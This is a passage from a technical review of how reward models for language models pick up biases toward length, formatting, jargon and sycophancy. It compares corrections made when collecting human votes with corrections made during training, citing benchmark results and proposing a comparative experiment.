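- if both answers belong to the prompt, the original human verdict stands;
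- if only one belongs to it, that one wins;
- if neither does, the pair is a tie.

On the ibuprofen question, a long, well-formatted answer about pruning roses loses even to a poor, short answer about ibuprofen, so length no longer predicts the winner. If the rose answer is instead paired with a short answer about train tickets, the pair is a tie, and the model loses accuracy if it scores the longer answer higher.

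Shuffling produced 14 extra pairs for each original one. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the extra pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, then rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The biggest gain, from 51.5% to 65.6%, was on "Chat Hard", which contains subtly flawed answers meant to mislead. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

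Language models trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, down from 2,416. Their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN reached 48.3% on the same test with even shorter answers, and slightly outscored the new method on the MT-Bench benchmark.

Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they argue that their extra pairs remove the causal link from such attributes to the verdict. The new pairs are easy to recognise because at least one answer is off topic, so a reward model could learn to ignore length when an answer is irrelevant and still reward it when both answers are relevant. The benchmark gains suggest that what the model learns from the new pairs partly carries over to pairs of relevant answers, but the training data don't guarantee this. Shuffling also can't remove a bias that depends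 on the prompt, such as a preference for flattery that agrees with the user's stated opinion, because the answer no longer expresses that agreement once it is moved to another question.

Later researchers have kept the idea. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that comparing answers with random answers to other prompts is effective. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a way to select the most useful ties from a fixed pool to stay within a training budget. It also summarises a 2026 theoretical paper by Moya and colleagues, which shows that training on ties reduces reliance on spurious features in aggregate.

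### Pairs built from causal rubrics

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add on-topic pairs as well. Their method, called Crome, assumes that the true reward depends only on a few causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance. Everything else, including length and formatting, is spurious, and nobody has to list it. They build the training data in four steps:

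1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies the causal attributes that matter for a question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse and is told to change as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "winner".
3. The method places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and only those it gets wrong or is unsure about stay in the training set.

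The third step is meant to correct a side effect of the second. Suppose the language model degrades the ibuprofen answer by deleting its warning. The original is now the preferred answer, but it is also longer, so training on the pair leads the reward model to give higher scores for both the warning and the extra words. When the same two answers follow a question about roses, neither the warning nor the length should raise the score.

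The loss has one part for winners and one for ties, with Δ as the difference between two scores:

loss = −Σ log σ(Δ) over pairs with a winner − (λ/2) × Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] over ties

The tie part is smallest when the two scores are equal. (The published equation has an extra minus sign that would reward unequal scores, but the intention is clear from the text.) Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

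They also tried labelling pairs of on-topic answers as ties. In one version, the language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. In another, it paraphrases an answer. Both are closer to the comparison an evaluator wants because the answers remain relevant, but any unintended difference in content makes the "tie" label wrong. Using unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while matching the content did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's verdict stays the same after changes that preserve meaning.

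The table shows RewardBench accuracy for models trained on the same public dataset, UltraFeedback. A pairwise model takes both answers as input together, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

| Base model and type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Crome minus RRM, Chat Hard | Crome minus RRM, Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | +1.3 | +12.4 |
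| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | −3.3 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% | −3.1 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% | −1.0 | +6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% | +6.3 | +7.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | +4.3 | +9.9 |

Crome has the best average in every row, but most of its lead over RRM comes from safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, where attractive but flawed answers should reveal a bias toward style, it did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons. The averages are therefore weak evidence that Crome removes more style bias than RRM. The reWordBench results are more relevant, and there the pairwise Gemma-2-9B version of Crome came out ahead on 21 of 23 kinds of change, such as paraphrasing and adding irrelevant text.

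Some of Crome's gain probably comes from the knowledge of the model that writes the pairs. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM in the pairwise Gemma-2-9B setting fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They reasonably see the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method itself helps.

Crome's theoretical guarantee is less useful for length because it assumes that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones. That assumption fails whenever adding a warning makes an answer longer. The ties under unrelated questions are meant to deal with this in practice. GPT-4 judged the comparisons of answers selected with each reward model, so these comparisons don't show whether people would prefer Crome's choices.

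### More votes and larger models

WorldPM suggests that some of the bias may go away with scale. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of forum answers, then compared how strongly each model's predictions and the human votes correlated with length and markdown. The predictions correlated more strongly with both features than the votes did, but the gap tended to shrink with more data and larger models. Both the votes and the predictions correlated more strongly with length than with markdown, in line with Arena's style coefficients.

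WorldPM also uses style control, but only to evaluate the finished reward model. Wang and colleagues fit a regression like Arena's, with the same four style features, but replace the difference between model scores with the difference in reward. Without the style terms, a reward model that ignores style looks worse than it is when style sways the voters. The adjustment changed results substantially on votes from Chatbot Arena and on verdicts by GPT-4, but hardly at all on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines. After adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human test sets. More training data still didn't improve the results on these subjective tests, and the researchers leave the reason open.

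Wang and colleagues also found a length bias in a test with objectively correct answers. In a set of programming problems, correct answers by one model, Claude 3 Haiku, were usually shorter than its wrong ones (the correlation between length and correctness was −0.62). A reward model that preferred short answers would have done well on them, so the researchers left them out.

### Editing a finished reward model

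Several methods from 2026 skip retraining. A typical reward model computes its score as w · v, where v is a long list of numbers that represents the answer and w is a list of weights. If researchers can find a direction d in that space that tracks a bias, they can remove it from the weights:

new w = w − (w · d) d

where d has length 1. The score then no longer responds to movement along d.

*HARVE* (2026) finds several such directions from a small set of matched good and "hacked" answers and removes them together. Across eight reward models, it improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general ability. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which attributes a reward model is sensitive to, so the developer doesn't have to name them, and sets how far to adjust each one for a new dataset. Averaged across five reward models, it raised results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points,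 outperforming two methods that require training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons associated with five known types of bias.

These edits take little compute, and they now seem to do better than retraining on the benchmarks tested. They work less well when the bias and the quality signal share a direction, because removing the bias also removes the quality signal. *One Bias After Another* puts sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in this category. All five reward models tested in the paper showed it, and simple linear edits didn't remove it.

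### When the bias moves somewhere else

A correction for length can also make another bias worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a recent reward model and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
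| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. The same training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The model probably became more confident because dropping hedges shortens answers and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra confidence made answers less accurate or whether they were less accurate simply because they were shorter. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have missed the problem.

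A penalty on length would also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the prompt.

The usual tests can't detect such shifts because they score a fixed collection of answers, while the trained model writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed collection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. When they pooled answers to all prompts, one published correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the correction left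 all four of the strongest reward models favouring shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured long or short answers.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved to another attribute. Twelve did show better results in the systems trained or selected with them, but there was no report of how they affected a stated list of other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model on at least two different language models and reporting the changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, although a bias could still have moved to an attribute that nobody measured.

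## Comparing control at elicitation with control in training

An evaluator with a fixed budget can pay for better votes, or collect ordinary votes and correct the reward model trained on them. One reason to pay for better votes is that no later correction can recover information missing from them. But a reward model can become biased even when the votes are barely biased, which is a reason to correct the training. How much each problem matters depends largely on how strongly length correlates with quality in the pairs raters see.

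### What poor overlap costs

Suppose an analyst knows how much the two answers in each pair differ in quality (q) and in length (L), and approximates the votes with a straight line:

vote = a × q + g × L + noise

The analyst wants to know *a*, the effect of quality with length held fixed. With n votes, the variance of the estimate is

Var(a) = σ² / (n × Var(q) × (1 − ρ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise and ρ is the correlation between q and L across pairs. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − ρ²), so the analyst needs that many times as many votes for the same precision. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

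If the analyst records only which answer is better and which is longer, ρ is twice the share of pairs in which the better answer is longer, minus 1.

| Better answer is the longer one in | ρ | Votes needed to match 1,000 uncorrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1,040 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1,560 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5,260 |
| 99.3% | 0.986 | 36,000 |

The last row uses the share in *JudgmentBench*, where only seven pairs in a thousand would have a better answer that is also shorter, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on those seven. The researchers instead wrote new, longer versions of the weaker answers, which was far cheaper than collecting 36 times as many votes.

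When the better answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs, however, the correlation requires only 4% more votes. If better answers are longer about as often as winning answers are in many public datasets, poor overlap is a weak reason to collect new votes. Controlled votes also take about 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones, if a vote takes 1.9 minutes and checking the edits adds a minute per pair. By this formula, they save time overall only when the better answer is the longer one in more than about 79% of pairs.

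Selecting pairs of equal length helps a ranking more than a reward model. A ranking estimates the gap between two AI models, which is present in every pair, so matched pairs lose none of it. A reward model learns from differences in quality, and when quality and length are correlated, answers of equal length tend to be close in quality too. In the linear approximation, matched pairs keep only a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in quality, where ρ is that correlation, and this loss cancels the gain in precision. Someone collecting votes for a reward model therefore has to create pairs that break the correlation, with good short answers and poor long ones.

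The formula also favors later correction, because it assumes that the analyst can measure quality and that a straight line fits. A reward model has to infer quality from the text. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, the theoretical paper by Moya and colleagues also explains why a model trained on votes can rely on length even with unlimited data. Winners may be longer on average, so length predicts the vote directly. Length may also correlate with real differences in quality and so gain some of their predictive power, which the paper calls leakage. Both problems come from the mix of pairs, so more votes on the same kind of pairs won't remove them.

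Balancing style on average isn't enough either. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method that adds pairs with the preferred style reversed until winners and losers have the same average style. The paper acknowledges that leakage remains when facts and style are correlated across pairs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing a reward model's design has inherent limits, and recommend collecting data in which researchers deliberately vary the features of the answers. In one experiment, they varied the correlation between truthfulness and following instructions in the training data. When it was 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the public dataset they used, reward models were right on 67.8% of new pairs like those in training but only 59.7% of pairs with a negative correlation. A formula generated the votes, so the experiment shows how reward models handle such data, not how people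 vote.

### When the reward model is more biased than people

The main evidence for correcting the training comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which studied five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote every answer twice, as in RATE, to produce one version with more of the attribute and one with less. Three online workers judged each pair for the first four attributes. Three of the researchers judged each pair for vagueness, because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

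Four reward models then scored the same pairs. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models did in 47.5%. Averaged over the five attributes, having more of an attribute correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

The people who judged the rewritten pairs did not supply the training data, so this result doesn't quite show that clean votes produce a biased reward model. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one had it. The training data therefore already favored structure and jargon, as the models did.

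Length is a better example. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the same training data and found that winners averaged 623 tokens and losers 707, including the prompt. An ordinary reward model trained on this data still tended to give longer answers higher scores on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.533. Longer answers on that benchmark may have been better, and a few very long losers could have pulled up the training average. But neither explanation accounts as well for the reward models' preference for lengthened versions of the same answer.

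To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, adding altered copies of existing answers to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute cut the average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench.

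| Attribute | Change in how often reward models prefer the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 85.7% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 77.3% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 74.1% |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 80.7% |

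The improvement comes from two attributes, vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on the other three rose by 1.7 points on average, although the interval for each includes zero. The researchers themselves were the human judges for the attribute with the largest improvement.

Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. The extra training penalised both attributes anyway, because the answer with the attribute lost in every new pair. Before correcting anything, a developer therefore needs human votes on counterfactual pairs to find out which attributes the reward model overvalues and by how much.

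The small change for length may reflect noise in the raters' judgments more than the method's effect. The raters' agreement of 71.9% was no better than chance, since random choices would score about 71% to 75% on this measure. No reward model could therefore have matched their majority verdicts closely.

The added pairs may also teach something unintended, since GPT-4o rewrote every losing response and none of the winning ones. ByteDance Seed chose not to make training pairs by adding errors, citing several studies in which reward models learned to recognise the edits.

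### A few hundred formatted pairs

Preference data with only a slight formatting bias can still bias a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with pairs that GPT-4 had scored and deleted those containing bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting, and trained a reward model on the mixture. To measure the resulting bias, they used 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, which also differed only in formatting.

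Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51.0% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%, which is a few hundred pairs. For bold type, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88.0%. So few pairs probably have this much effect because nothing but the formatting explains the verdict in them. In ordinary votes the content differs too, so the same number of biased votes might have less effect.

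These results give evaluators a reason to clean votes carefully, but they also suggest that the cleaning would have to be nearly perfect. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared deleting the formatted pairs with correcting for formatting during training, using a separate head like the one ODIN uses for length. Li and colleagues later tested their own method, DIR, on similar data with a newer base model. DIR penalises the reward model when its internal representation of a pair reveals which answer has the attribute.

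| Treatment | Prefers bold version | Prefers version with a list | Average RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84% |
| Delete pairs with formatting | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78% |
| Separate head | 50.5% | 53.0% | 86% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 89% |

All three treatments removed nearly all of the format bias, but deletion lowered accuracy because it threw away 57% of the pairs. An evaluator controlling format at elicitation would collect new votes to replace the deleted ones, so this is not a fair test of that approach. The separate head has difficulty with rare features. Fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold type, and accuracy fell sharply until Zhang and colleagues reordered the data so that formatted answers appeared together.

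Length is harder to remove. DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, although that was the lowest correlation of any method Li and colleagues tested.

### An early comparison of fixes

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first broad comparison of stages. They trained language models on three kinds of preferences: human votes on answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical forums (Stack), and automatically labelled dialogues (RLCD). They then tried fixes to the data, the reward model's training, and the language model's optimisation. The table gives each system's average answer length in tokens and its win rate against a system trained without the fix.

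| Fix | Stage | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | – | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Balance the length differences | Data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Add answers to other prompts as losers | Data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Train only on pairs the model is unsure of | Reward model | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Subtract a length penalty from the reward | Optimisation | – | – | 72, 44% |
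| Keep the model closer to its starting point | Optimisation | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |

A dash marks a fix with no result, usually because training failed. No fix worked in all three settings. Changing the data gave the best results, but only on Stack. Language models simulating annotators judged the answers, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may have a length bias themselves.

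Balancing meant discarding pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is hardly better than guessing. Apparently the model could learn little from those human votes besides a preference for length, as we would expect from the argument for better elicitation. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model was still biased after training on balanced data, as we would expect from the argument for correcting the training.

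Training fixes can also remove legitimate preferences for longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which length balancing and a two-headed reward model each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to want a longer answer.

### Asking raters for their reasons

A hybrid approach is to collect each rater's reason along with the vote and use both in training. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ReCouPLe, which was tested on simulated robots, not on text. In one set of tasks, a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always has the same colour during training. The votes therefore cannot show whether the user cares about size or colour,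 but a reason such as "the cube is larger" can.

A language model turns the reason into a direction ψ in the space where the reward model represents the robot's behaviour. ReCouPLe splits the representation *v* into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder:

v = v₁ + v₂, where v₁ = (v · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

Training pushes the reward from v₁ to explain the vote. The stricter of two versions also pushes the reward from v₂ to be equal for both behaviours, so that colour can't determine the outcome.

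Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the right behaviour. On the task of picking up a cube, an ordinary reward model was right 54% of the time, while ReCouPLe, trained on two tasks, was right 82% of the time. A simpler method that used the reasons only as an extra training signal reached 62%, so the way the reasons are used in training also matters. When only a quarter of the votes came with a reason, ReCouPLe was still right 78% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised ReCouPLe's accuracy to 91% but hardly helped the other methods.

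A program generated the votes and the reasons, so every reason was true. People's reasons are less reliable. A rater swayed by length might sincerely write "more thorough", and the method would then strengthen whatever the reward model associates with thoroughness, including length. Asking raters to mark the passage that decided their vote might make them less likely to mistake length for thoroughness, but that would need testing.

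### An experiment to compare the two

A brief search of preprints found no study that spends the same budget on each approach and tests the resulting reward models on the same held-out human judgements. An experiment on length could use four arms:

| | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on ordinary pairs | Baseline | Control in training |
| Votes on controlled pairs | Control at elicitation | Both |

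If each set of votes gets 317 hours of rating, raters can cast 10,000 votes on ordinary pairs at 1.9 minutes per vote, or about 6,600 on controlled pairs if checking the edits adds a minute per vote. The researchers should collect two sets of ordinary votes, one in which the better answer is longer in 60% of pairs and one in which it is longer in 95%. By the variance formula, these sets are about as informative as 9,600 and 1,900 votes in which length and quality are uncorrelated. Correction in training should therefore do better in the first case, and control at elicitation in the second. ByteDance Seed's annotators saw a reward model's suggested ranking, but raters in this comparison should not, since it could carry the model's bias into the votes.

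For the test, nine people would judge each of 800 new pairs of answers of equal length. The researchers would then pad the winner in half of the pairs and the loser in the other half, and check that the padding adds no content. The test measures how often a reward model picks the answer people preferred before the padding. A reward model that favours long or short answers gains nothing overall from that preference. The padding should come from a different language model than the one that wrote the training edits, so that reward models can't succeed by recognising those edits.

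If two reward models disagree on a quarter of the test pairs, 800 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of a difference comes from chance in training. The researchers should also tune a language model with each reward model and have people compare the answers. They should report how confident and correct the answers are, as well as how long, in case the bias has shifted from length to another trait.

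The three sets of votes and the test would take about 1,180 hours. That would cost roughly $18,000 at the $15 an hour that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid online workers, though experts would cost much more.

### Choosing where to control

Until someone runs such an experiment, the choice must rest on both tests and reasoning. In the table, overlap is "good" if the better answer is shorter in at least about a fifth of pairs. That threshold comes from the cost example above and would change with other prices. "Experiment" means that researchers have tested the recommended step, though not always with human votes.

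| Purpose | Overlap | Money for new votes | Attribute | Recommended control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Good | No | Length or formatting | Adjust the votes and publish the raw ranking too | Argument, with observational data |
| Ranking | Poor | Yes | Length | Collect votes on matched pairs | Argument |
| Ranking | Any | Yes | Formatting | Show all answers in one template | Argument |
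| Safety check | Any | Yes | Length | Ask about safety, using answers of equal length that keep every warning | Argument |
| Safety check | Any | Yes | Confident tone | Keep the hedges and give raters quotations from sources | Experiment, but on single sentences |
| Reward model | Good | No | Formatting | Use a separate head or DIR | Experiment, with GPT-4's labels |
| Reward model | Good | A little | Length | Correct in training, then check against human votes on counterfactual pairs | Experiment, with mixed results |
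| Reward model | Poor | Yes | Length | Create pairs that break the link with quality, then correct in training | Argument, plus an experiment with synthetic votes |
| Reward model | Any | Yes | Confident tone | Have people check the claims before others vote | Argument |
| Any | Poor | No | Any | Report the raw result and the imbalance, without a corrected figure | Argument |
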